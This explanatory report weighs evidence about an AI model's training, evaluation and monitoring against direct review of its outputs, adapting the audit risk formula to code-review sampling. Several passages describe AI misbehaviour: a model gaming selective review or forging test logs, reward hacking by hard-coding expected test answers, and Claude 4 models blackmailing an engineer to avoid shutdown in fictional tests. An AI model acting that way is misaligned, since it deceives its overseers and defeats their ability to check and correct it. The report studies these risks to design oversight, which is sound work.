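# Assuring the AI process versus checking its outputs directly

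## What is the difference between assuring the process and checking the output?

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work need some reason to believe that the work is good. Someone can check the work directly by reading the code, rerunning the calculation, or comparing the summary with the document. Or someone can examine how the developer trained the system, how it performed in tests, and what safeguards surround it while it runs. Financial auditors have long faced the same choice. They can examine a company's transactions directly, or they can check that the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people sign every large payment, would have stopped a false entry. They have a formula for how far one approach can make up for the other.

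In this report, the overseer is whoever must decide whether to rely on the model's work, such as a developer, customer, auditor or regulator. Process evidence is evidence about the model's training, evaluation and monitoring. An output check examines one particular piece of the model's work against a specification, which states the requirements for that piece. A flaw is a defect serious enough that the overseer would have rejected the work had they known about it.

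Suppose a software developer's model makes 10,000 code changes a month, and the staff can carefully review about 300 of them, or 3%. The developer, who is the overseer here, can tolerate a flaw rate of 1%, or up to 100 flawed changes a month. A flaw here means a problem like letting one customer read another's invoices, not an ugly variable name. If a careful review takes an hour, 300 reviews keep about two engineers busy full time, and reviewing every change would take more than sixty.

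The figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 7,524 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) in the public repository of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. That is over 500 a month, so a company with twenty such projects would merge more than 10,000 a month. Some companies are also deliberately raising the volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling its merged pull requests per engineer.

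### Looking at the work, looking at its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate whether the output of a process has a given property. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the output, and process-focused to the extent that it examines the process. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook. A reader can judge its accuracy by working through the physics, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most buyers can only do the second. For the developer who wants to know whether a code change is free of flaws, the output is the code change, and the process is the model together with its training and safeguards.

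In practice the two kinds of evaluation depend on each other. Carlsmith imagines checking whether an employee has written buggy code, using a review that is good enough to catch innocent mistakes but would miss a bug the employee was trying to hide. The review can still be adequate if the reviewer has separate grounds for thinking that the employee is hiding nothing. Those grounds are process evidence, because they concern the employee rather than the code, and the review depends on them even if the reviewer never thinks about it. A detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent likewise assumes that the suspect could not have invented such a good story, so the same story would prove very little if it came from a superintelligence.

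Output checks that assume nothing about who or what produced the output are hard to find. Carlsmith offers factoring as a possible example. Given 53 and 61 as the prime factors of 3,233, anyone can multiply them to check, no matter who or what proposed them. Standard tests of a solar cell do rest on an assumption about its maker. They will show whether an ordinary company's cell works, but a sufficiently capable adversary might build one that passes the tests and still doesn't work.

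Most code is more like the solar cell than the factoring problem. Someone reviewing a colleague's code usually knows that the colleague was trying to write good code, and code review practices developed with that knowledge in the background. Carlsmith similarly observes that people who evaluate human research often have good evidence that its author was doing their best, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Without it, the output check has to be stronger than the one that was enough for people.

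### One output or all of them

Engineers in older fields made the same distinction long ago. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) separates evidence about the "product" itself from evidence about how people built it. The first kind includes tests and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), and the second includes the developers' qualifications and their adherence to coding standards.

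Process evidence applies to every output, but only on average. Checking one output can establish a great deal about it without adding to what is known about the rest. If the developer's process evidence supports a flaw rate of 1%, the developer should expect about 100 flawed changes among this month's 10,000 but can't tell which ones they are. A careful review of one change may well find any flaw in it, but the other 9,999 remain unchecked. If staff choose the 300 changes at random, their reviews also provide an estimate of the flaw rate in the whole batch. Even then, the developer has detailed knowledge of only those 300 changes and an average for the other 9,700.

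Drug manufacturers favour assuring the process for a related reason. They cannot sell a tablet after dissolving it to test it, so they test a few and infer the quality of the rest from how the factory made them. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Guidance for Industry* on validating manufacturing processes lists among its principles that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure quality, and that manufacturers must control each step of production.

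However, inferring a good product from a good process leaves what Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call a "large inductive gap". They propose to narrow it with an explicit argument about the software itself. Rushby describes the same difficulty in aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. In response, the DO-178B guidelines list 66 objectives for reviewing, testing and documenting the most critical software, and 28 for software at the fourth of the five levels. All of these objectives concern correctness, and Rushby found that little attention had been paid to why meeting 66 of them instead of 28 should lead to a particular, lower rate of failure. The safety record of aircraft software was nevertheless excellent when he wrote. He gives part of the credit to conditions outside the guidelines, including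 slow change and companies with a long history of safety work, neither of which AI developers can claim.

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the training process instead of any one model. This takes process evidence about as far as it can go. The process is a program that runs in an environment with its own training data and produces a model. A tester would run it in many simulated environments, each with a written criterion of failure. If the process fails in a fraction ε of environments, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A process that fails one time in ten would pass fifty runs in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so a long record without failures is good evidence that ε is low.

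That evidence supports a probabilistic guarantee about other environments drawn from the same distribution. For the real world, the environment that matters, it gives only a probability, and only if the simulations are varied enough that the real world could plausibly be one of them. Kalai acknowledges this condition and the cost of training a new model in every simulation.

### Training, evaluation and monitoring

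Process evidence about an AI model starts with its training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers collect and filter data, pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and then post-train it for particular uses. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For code, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. An overseer who knows the data and the rewards can anticipate some of the model's habits. If the model was rewarded only for passing tests, the overseer has reason to check for code that passes its tests but does little else.

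Evaluation means giving the trained model tasks and grading the results. It is part of assuring the process, even though the grader looks at outputs, because the overseer will rely on outputs other than the ones graded. Carlsmith accordingly treats process evidence as a problem of generalisation. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and take success there as evidence about level 3. The last step is an inference about the model, and it fails if the model is deliberately manipulating the evidence. It can also fail without manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

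The same reasoning applies to outside audits. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor examines its procedures and documents. The distinction is about who does the testing, though it resembles the one between output and process. Either way, the overseer gets process evidence unless the auditor examines the specific work the overseer is about to accept.

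Monitoring is harder to classify. A monitor, often another AI model, reads the working model's actions as they happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user. A monitor resembles a reviewer in that it reads individual actions, but for the overseer it is another safeguard within the process, and its reliability has to be demonstrated like that of any other. If the developer runs a monitor over all 10,000 changes and it raises no alarm, that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor seldom misses a flaw, so someone has to measure its miss rate. OpenAI tried this on a small scale by replaying situations in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards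 caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

Some software researchers would like this kind of evidence to take over part of the reviewer's job. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) proposes that developers shift their attention from the code to whether they have enough justification for relying on it. The justification would cover how the AI agent plans and uses tools, and whether it represents its uncertainty accurately. Deciding how much justification is enough is difficult, and it is most of the problem when 9,700 changes a month go unread.

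### Process supervision is something else

AI researchers also use "process" and "outcome" to distinguish two kinds of training reward, which can be confusing. Suppose a model works through a problem in T steps and then gives an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as one that depends only on the answer, with a value of 1 if a verifier finds it correct and 0 otherwise. It defines a process reward as a sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each step. Training on process rewards is called process supervision.

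Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for supervising the process in an essay titled *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. People can judge now whether each step of the reasoning behind a thirty-year forecast is sound, but training on outcomes would mean waiting thirty years to see which forecasts came true. Ought also expected that increasingly capable systems, if trained only on outcomes, would learn to game the outcome measure. However, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the scores for each step usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit, whereas a reward for the final answer is hard to cheat as long as the verifier is trustworthy.

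Choosing whether to reward final answers or reasoning steps is a training decision, whereas assuring the process depends on what an overseer knows. A developer can train a model purely on final answers and still collect plenty of process evidence about it. Another can reward every reasoning step and disclose nothing, leaving its customers with only output checks. If a developer did use process supervision, the overseer can weigh that along with other facts about the training.

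### Three grounds for trusting a powerful system

Carlsmith sorts process evidence about an AI into two broad categories: studies of how its behaviour generalises, and transparency, meaning methods for examining its internal thoughts and motivations. Other writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have drawn a similar distinction for an extreme case, the launch of a system powerful enough to decide the world's future in a single act. Even 50% confidence that the launch will go well needs some justification. It could be justified by an output check, in which someone reviews the system's plan and finds it good. It could also be justified by understanding the system's thinking well enough to know which considerations went into the plan, or by the system's long record of success on similar tasks.

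Pessimists find all of these insufficient, arguing that reviewers could not evaluate such a plan. It might be an enormous string of commands that encodes DNA for a protein factory, which would then build further machinery, and nobody could confirm that the plan does this and nothing else. A realistic plan would also branch. The system would build a laboratory, run experiments, and choose its next step based on the results, so anyone who approves the plan approves decisions the system has yet to make. Reviewers would have to trust the system's thinking, so checking the output would require evidence about the process.

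The pessimists argue that understanding the system's thinking won't work because developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, and have little grasp of what goes on inside. They hold this objection least firmly. They also argue that a long record won't provide assurance, because there is no safe way to test a decisive act, and a system capable of carrying one out could probably tell a test from the real thing. It would then have every incentive to behave well until the tests were over.

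Much of this argument is weaker for 10,000 code changes a month, because it assumes one irreversible act by a system that could overpower everyone else. The developer can undo most code changes, an engineer can read one in an hour, and this month's work resembles last month's closely enough for past results to help predict new ones. The worry about rehearsals is more relevant here. A model that could tell which changes the staff were going to review could write those carefully and be careless with the others, so its record on reviewed changes would be no guide to the rest. Choosing changes for review at random helps, provided that the model cannot predict the selection. Reviewers can still miss a well-hidden bug, so the developer also needs some evidence about the model itself.

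## How does the audit risk model trade one kind of evidence for the other?

The developer can rely partly on the model's safeguards and partly on the staff's 300 reviews, and has to decide how much to rely on each. Auditors plan this split with the audit risk model, a formula that multiplies probabilities. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US public companies, defines the model's parts in *AS 1101*. Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor approves financial statements containing a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud big enough to matter to investors. Inherent risk (IR) is how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the controls fail to prevent or detect it in time, and detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures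 miss it.

For the developer, the equivalent of a material misstatement is a bad batch, in which more than 100 of a month's 10,000 changes are flawed. Inherent risk is the chance that the batch would be bad if nothing prevented or caught the flaws. Control risk is the chance that safeguards such as automatic tests and the monitor fail to reduce the number of flawed changes to 100 or fewer. Detection risk is the chance that the staff's reviews don't reveal that the batch is bad.

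### Three failures in a row

The developer accepts a bad batch only if the model writes too many flaws, the safeguards leave too many of them in place, and the reviews miss this. Suppose the model would write too many flaws in 80 months out of 100. If the safeguards fail in half of those months, 40 bad batches reach the reviewers. If the reviews miss a tenth of those, the developer accepts 4 bad batches. Audit risk is 4%, or 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1. In general:

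AR = IR × CR × DR

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that several events all happen. It is exact if each factor counts only the cases that got past the one before, so the 0.5 must be the safeguards' failure rate in the 80 months when there was too much to catch. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler make this point in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). Identical controls are more likely to let a misstatement through at a riskier firm, so an auditor who looks only at the controls will get the product wrong. The auditors they studied did seem to adjust each assessment to the earlier ones.

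Rearranging the formula as DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR) shows the trade. Once the overseer has set an acceptable audit risk, a lower control risk permits a higher detection risk, so the overseer can check fewer outputs.

*The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces the idea to a 1972 article in which Elliott and Rogers proposed that auditors accept more risk in their samples when a company's controls are good. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted it the same year in different notation, S = 1 − (1 − R)/(1 − C). Here R is the overall reliability the auditor wants, C is the reliance on controls, and S is the reliability that the direct tests must supply. If R is 95% and C is 50%, S is 90%, which means a detection risk of 10%. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) reports that the AICPA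 at first left inherent risk out by setting it at one, because it thought the risk too difficult and costly to quantify, and made it a separate factor in 1983.

### Splitting detection risk

Auditors have two ways of finding a misstatement themselves. They can examine individual items, which they call a test of details, or they can compare a total with what they would expect it to be. An auditor might, for instance, compare a company's inventory with its recent purchases, production and sales. The second method is an analytical procedure. Giving each its own factor produces a longer formula:

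AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that the analytical procedures miss the misstatement, and TD is the risk that the test of details then misses it too. The formula stood in the appendix to PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, which is no longer in force, and the current standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, carries it over along with a table of worked values. The part of the table below assumes an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. Each cell gives the highest TD the auditor can allow. (PCAOB drops the decimals and prints 16% for 16.7%.)

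| Control risk | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | test may be unnecessary | test may be unnecessary | 50% |
| 30% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 10% | 5% |

In the bottom right cell, the auditor gets no assurance from controls or analytical procedures, so the test of details has to bring the risk down to 5% by itself. In the two cells without a figure, the other factors have already brought the risk down to 5% or less. No row has a control risk of zero, because the PCAOB assumes that no control is completely effective.

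The developer could use a kind of analytical procedure, such as comparing this month's crash reports, or the number of changes that engineers later reversed, with the figures for earlier months. Setting AP at 100% gives no credit for such comparisons, which leaves a direct trade-off between the safeguards and the reviews.

### From a percentage to a number of reviews

The staff still have to work out how many changes to read for a TD of 10%. Suppose 1% of the changes in the batch are flawed, which is exactly the limit, and the staff pick changes at random. Each change they pick has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that n changes are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. If the developer accepts the batch only when every reviewed change is sound, the required sample is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most TD. A batch with more flaws would be less likely to pass.

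| Control risk | Allowable TD | Flawless reviews required |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 179 |
| 10% | 50% | 69 |

(The calculation assumes that a reviewer who reads a flawed change always notices the flaw. It also ignores the fact that the staff never draw the same change twice, which would lower the 299 by about five.)

Without any process evidence, the developer needs 299 flawless reviews, almost exactly as many as its staff can manage. If control risk is 10%, 69 are enough, which frees 230 reviews for other work. Because the sample size depends on the logarithm of TD, each halving of control risk saves 69 reviews, whether it is from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. The cut from 10% to 5% would take the sample to zero, but it is presumably much harder to justify, since showing that safeguards fail only one time in twenty takes more evidence than showing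 that they fail one time in two.

Requiring a flawless sample means rejecting many acceptable batches. If 0.5% of the changes in a batch are flawed, half of what the developer can tolerate, 299 reviews would find no flaws only about 22% of the time, so the developer would reject most such batches. Allowing one flaw in the sample would help, but keeping the same 5% risk would then take 473 reviews, more than the staff can do. With 69 reviews, the same batch passes about 71% of the time, so good process evidence reduces false alarms as well as labour. The PCAOB calls this kind of false alarm incorrect rejection and treats it as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the correct conclusion.

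Control risk is the chance that the safeguards leave a bad batch bad, which is different from the share of flaws they miss. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of flaws. If 3% of the model's changes are flawed, about 0.3% are still flawed after monitoring, so the batch is fine and control risk is close to zero. If 20% are flawed, about 2% are still flawed after monitoring, so the batch is bad every month and control risk is close to 100%. A developer who measures a monitor's miss rate at 10% therefore can't enter 10% in the formula as control risk without also knowing roughly how many flaws the monitor will face.

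### If the control risk is wrong

Suppose the developer puts control risk at 10% and plans 69 reviews, but the safeguards don't work at all, so control risk is actually 100%. The reviews still have a 50% chance of missing a batch that is 1% flawed, so audit risk is 100% × 100% × 50%, or 50%, rather than the 5% the developer believes. Audit risk is proportional to control risk, so a true control risk of 30% would mean an audit risk of 15%.

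The formula doesn't allow for this. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, gives the example of an auditor who studies a company's controls and estimates their risk of failure at 30% when it is really 50%. All versions of the model at the time left out the possibility of such errors, and he thought a complete version would have to include it.

The 69 reviews do give some protection against a disaster. A batch with 5% of its changes flawed would pass them only about 3% of the time, but one with 2% flawed, double the tolerable rate, would pass about a quarter of the time. By wrongly trusting the safeguards, the developer mostly loses the ability to notice batches moderately above the tolerable rate. A 2% rate still means 200 flawed changes a month, which would let many customers read each other's invoices.

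### What auditors may not trade away

Taken literally, the formula would let a developer with a control risk of 5% skip the reviews. Auditors can't do the equivalent, because PCAOB's *AS 2301* limits how far evidence about controls can replace direct tests. PCAOB wrote these rules for company accounts and they don't cover AI, so they apply to the developer below only by analogy.

To assess control risk below the maximum, an auditor must obtain evidence that the controls relied on were well designed and worked throughout the period of reliance. Results from previous years can reduce the amount of new evidence needed but can't replace it, and a control that has changed significantly since its last test must be tested again. For the developer, the equivalent is an update to the model or the monitor. If a new version arrives on the 15th and nobody has tested the safeguards with it, control risk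 for the second half of the month goes back to 100%. The second 5,000 changes would then need nearly 300 reviews of their own, on top of the 69 for the first 5,000, because the size of a sample hardly depends on the size of the batch it comes from.

The PCAOB ranks tests of controls by the strength of the evidence they produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the control, watching it operate, inspecting the records it leaves, and performing the control again. Asking is never sufficient by itself. An engineer's assurance that the monitor works well would count as asking, while running the monitor again on changes with known flaws would count as performing the control again.

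PCAOB's example for inspecting records uses the same arithmetic as the developer's reviews. If the auditor can tolerate a control lapsing 5% of the time, 60 records without a lapse may be enough, since a control that lapsed that often would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of producing them. Kinney explains that the number 60 was chosen to show auditors that a sample of 5 or 10 was too small, and was never meant as a standard. Sixty clean records could support the developer's belief that the monitor screens at least 95% of changes, but they would not be evidence that it recognises flaws in the changes it screens.

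Clean reviews do not show that the safeguards work. The model may have written few flaws that month, so the reviews could have come back clean even with the monitor switched off. PCAOB rules require auditors to test a control directly instead of inferring its effectiveness from the absence of errors. Finding errors, however, can show that a control is weaker than assumed. An auditor who finds errors that the risk assessment gave no reason to expect must revise the assessment and the remaining tests. A developer who planned 69 reviews based on a 10% control risk and then finds three flaws in them should doubt the 10%.

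Some risks call for direct tests however good the controls are. The auditor should carry out tests aimed specifically at each significant risk, and PCAOB always classes fraud as a significant risk. The developer might also treat changes to login and payment code as significant risks, along with any sign that the model was hiding something. If there were 100 login and payment changes a month and staff read them all, 200 reviews would remain for a random sample of the other changes. If those 200 reviews found no flaws, TD would be 13.4%, and the developer would need to show that control risk was no more than about 37%.

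Auditors must do some direct testing of every significant account, even where there is no special risk and however low they judge control risk to be. This is partly because managers can override controls and the people who operate them can make mistakes, and no test of the controls removes those possibilities. The cells without a figure in the sampling table are consistent with this rule, because the analytical procedures that remain also count as direct tests. By analogy, the developer should always review some outputs, however strong the process evidence is.

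The last limit is on direct tests, which sometimes can't provide enough evidence, so the auditor has to test controls. PCAOB gives the example of information that exists only in electronic form, whose reliability usually depends on the controls over its accuracy and completeness. This may be the closest analogy to AI review, because a reviewer who reads a code change often relies on a log showing that the tests ran and passed. If the model could have written that log itself, reading the change carefully won't show whether the tests passed. PCAOB also points out that an auditor can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, the developer's staff draw their 300 changes from a list of 10,000. If the model altered something that never reached the list, no number of reviews will find it, and only a control over what the model can alter will help.

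### Where the percentages come from

The inputs to this arithmetic are mostly opinions. PCAOB warns that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering everything that affects the individual risks, and says only that some auditors find it useful in planning. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992) offers a guide for turning verbal judgements of controls into numbers. Controls that deserve substantial reliance get a risk of 10% to 30%, those that deserve moderate reliance get 20% to 70%, and those that deserve little or none get 60% to 100%. The bands overlap, and they are so wide that, with an audit risk of 5%, "moderate reliance" could mean anywhere from 138 to 263 reviews.

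The audit risk implied by auditors' ratings of each factor doesn't always match their intuitive estimate either. Prinsloo reports a 1988 study by Daniel in which the ratings implied an audit risk of 1%, while the auditors' intuitive figure was 5%. Many practitioners prefer to rate risk as low, medium or high.

Inherent risk is probably the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody has seen how often material errors would occur without controls. Kinney compares the problem to airport security. A security worker might have a decent idea of how often a plane leaves with a gun on board, but wouldn't know how many passengers would carry guns if there were no security. Passengers also behave as they do partly because they expect a search. Kinney therefore preferred to estimate inherent and control risk together, as the chance that a material error occurs and gets past the controls.

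The same approach seems better for AI. It isn't clear what the model's work would be like "if nothing were done", since there would be no model without its training. The developer can instead count how often a batch has come through the whole process with more than 1% of its changes flawed. If that happened in 3 of the last 20 months, the joint risk is roughly 15%, TD can be 33%, and 110 flawless reviews are enough. Twenty months is a short record, and it is only relevant if the model hasn't changed much in the meantime, but the estimate is based on observed results. A joint estimate also avoids an error that Kinney feared, in which auditors allow for low inherent risk when they judge the controls and then multiply by inherent risk again. A developer would make the same error by using one good test result to justify both a low IR and a low CR.

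### Five per cent of what?

The criticism that auditing scholars have discussed most would apply even if every input were correct. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50% and TD is 10%, the formula gives an audit risk of 5%, but this doesn't mean that 5% of the batches the developer accepts are bad.

Over 100 months, the safeguards leave 50 batches bad. The reviews stop 45 of these and let 5 through. The other 50 batches are good, and for the moment suppose that the reviews pass all of them. The developer has then accepted 55 batches, of which 5 are bad, so the chance that an accepted batch is bad is 5 in 55, or 9.1%. The 5% is a joint probability, the chance that a batch is bad and that the developer accepts it. The 9.1% is a posterior probability, the chance that a batch is bad given that the developer has accepted it. With AP at 100%, the two are related by

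posterior risk = (IR × CR × TD) ÷ (IR × CR × TD + 1 − IR × CR).

Anyone about to release the code presumably cares about the second number. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, makes this argument about the Australian version of the model and adds that the two measures need not rise and fall together.

*Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes a multiplicative model for planning in the United States and Britain, and a posterior model in Canada. Leslie, a Canadian practitioner, argued for the posterior model at a symposium in 1984. He considered an account with a 75% chance of containing a material error, controls with a 30% chance of missing it, analytical procedures with a 40% chance and a test of details with a 25% chance. The multiplicative model gives a risk of 2.25%, and the posterior model gives 8.26%. To get the risk down to 3%, an auditor using the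 posterior model would need a sample more than twice as large. When the chance of an error is only 25%, the two models give 0.75% and 0.99%, so the choice between them hardly matters. The danger of testing too small a sample is therefore greatest when the auditor already has reason to expect an error.

Kinney, replying at the same symposium, agreed that the American formula could understate the risk but thought Leslie's needed correcting too. Leslie had counted accounts as clean only if no material error arose in the first place. Accounts are also clean when the controls catch and correct an error, and counting those cases lowers the posterior risk. The formula above includes them. Without them, the example with an inherent risk of 100% would have a posterior risk of 100%, since no batch starts out good. Leslie left them out because an auditor can find out what the controls caught. A developer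 who sees in the monitor's log that it flagged nothing can't credit it with cleaning up the batch.

Kinney's other correction raises the developer's estimated risk. Both formulas assume that good work always passes, but reviews sometimes reject good batches, which leaves bad ones as a larger share of those accepted. In Kinney's example this raised the risk only from 0.99% to 1.16%. The effect can be much bigger for the developer, who accepts only flawless samples. Suppose that 0.5% of the changes in each of the 50 good batches are flawed. A TD of 10% requires 230 reviews, and such a batch gets through them without a flaw about 32% of the time. The developer then accepts about 16 good batches and the same 5 bad ones, so nearly a quarter of the accepted batches are bad, while the audit risk formula still gives 5%.

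Classifying every account as either good or bad also causes problems when the error is close to the limit. Leslie imagined an account equally likely to be one dollar over the limit or one dollar under it. No sample can distinguish the two cases, so after a clean test the chance that the account is over the limit is still about 50%. Woodhead goes further in another paper, arguing that direct tests will leave the posterior risk unchanged unless the chance of rejection jumps at exactly the size of error that counts as material. That seems too strong for the developer, whose batches might have flaws in 0.1% of their changes one month and 5% the next, because 299 reviews distinguish those rates very well. But it is a fair warning about a process whose flaw rate always stays near 1%.

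Kinney still defended the simple formula. It identifies the factors that matter and the direction in which each should change the tests. He had never heard its critics say they avoided it because they wanted larger samples. An auditor who strongly expected errors would probably estimate and correct them instead of testing whether there were any. He also suspected that the guesswork in the inputs might outweigh any gain from refining the model.

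Others distinguished between planning an audit and judging its results. Prinsloo quotes Cushing and Loebbecke, who wanted auditors to use the model only for planning, and Aldersley, who conceded much of the criticism in 1989 but thought the models "not yet ready for the scrap heap". Limiting the model to planning is sensible for the developer too. The developer can use the formula to set the number of reviews at the start of the month, but should work out the posterior risk at the end from what the reviews found.

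The distinction matters most when reviewers find a flaw. According to Prinsloo, Kinney warned in 1983 that auditors who get a worse result than they planned for and then extend the sample can end up with more risk than the formula indicates. Suppose that when the staff find a flaw in the first 69 changes, they review another 69 and accept the batch if they find none in those. A batch with 1% of its changes flawed then has two chances to pass, and passes about 75% of the time instead of 50%. Kinney's remedy was to accept the accounts only if every part of the original plan had met its target. For the developer, that means deciding before the first review what to do if the staff find a flaw.

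## What can knowledge of a model's training tell us about its work?

To use the audit risk formula, the developer needs a figure for control risk. The developer could base it on the model supplier's account of how the model was trained, including the data, the rewards and whatever the supplier did to make the model behave well. Such accounts can be very detailed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company Reflection pre-trained its open model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reflection then trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks, during which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it got that number by testing the finished model.

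Nobody knows how to calculate such a number from how a model was trained. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers control only a few settings, such as the learning rate and the order of the data. No concise theory yet explains how the small updates made during training produce the model's large-scale behaviour. Rougher predictions are possible, though, and researchers have tested several.

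### Which habits will grow

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior tends to accompany reward, intended or not. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts at a programming task by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The cheating attempts pass 90% of the time and the honest ones 50%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its pass rate, the share of cheating after one round is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 16.7%. The odds of cheating grow by a factor of 1.8 each round, so after four rounds more than half of the attempts are cheating. Anyone who knew the reward and the two pass rates could have predicted this increase.

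The general version is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let w be the weight that training gives to the attempt, scaled to average 1. The change in the average trait is then

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs).

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the weight, which is positive if attempts with the trait earn more reward. In the cheating example, it accounts for the whole 6.7 percentage point rise. The second term covers changes in the trait's score for the same attempt, which can happen because training alters the model that produces the score.

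*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a model learning to solve school mathematics problems, rewarded only for correct answers. The traits were 15 features of the model's internal activity. The experimenters let training change only the layers after the one where they measured these features, which fixed the second term at zero. The equation accurately described how the features changed over 20 rounds of training. This is a small, simplified case, and a supplier training a commercial model can't hold the second term at zero.

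Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has the more practical aim of measuring which training pressures make unwanted traits more common. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked on the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Such calculations require knowing how often a trait accompanies reward. A supplier can log this during training, but a customer who reads only a description of the rewards has to guess.

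### Lessons that carry over, and lessons that don't

The best evidence that good training can shape behaviour in unfamiliar situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers thought the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, whereas the tests gave the models tools and let them act on their own.

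Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a dilemma much like those in the tests and declines to misbehave. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the transcripts with instructions that led the AI to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

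A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked equally well. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The training had therefore carried over from giving advice in a chat to acting alone with tools, which is a very different situation.

This is encouraging about training, but less so about predicting its results from a description. Someone who read summaries of the datasets would probably have expected the 10,000 refusals of nearly identical temptations to work best. Small details of the method also mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A supplier's summary might easily leave out such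 a detail, and the researchers learned its importance only by training a model without that step and testing the result.

Earlier stages of training can matter as much as later ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. An overseer who knows only about the final stage may therefore miss what determines how the model generalises.

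Knowing whether a model's training resembled its tests is useful, even when this predicts little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after it was trained on imitations of the test scenarios. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the imitations. If a supplier reports a near-perfect test score, the developer should ask whether the model was trained on anything similar to the test.

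*Teaching Claude Why* concentrates on methods that worked. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a broader assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That seems the safer assumption for an overseer who doesn't know which methods a supplier used. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. For a company that buys code, cheating on tests is probably a bigger worry than blackmail.

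### Data that looks harmless

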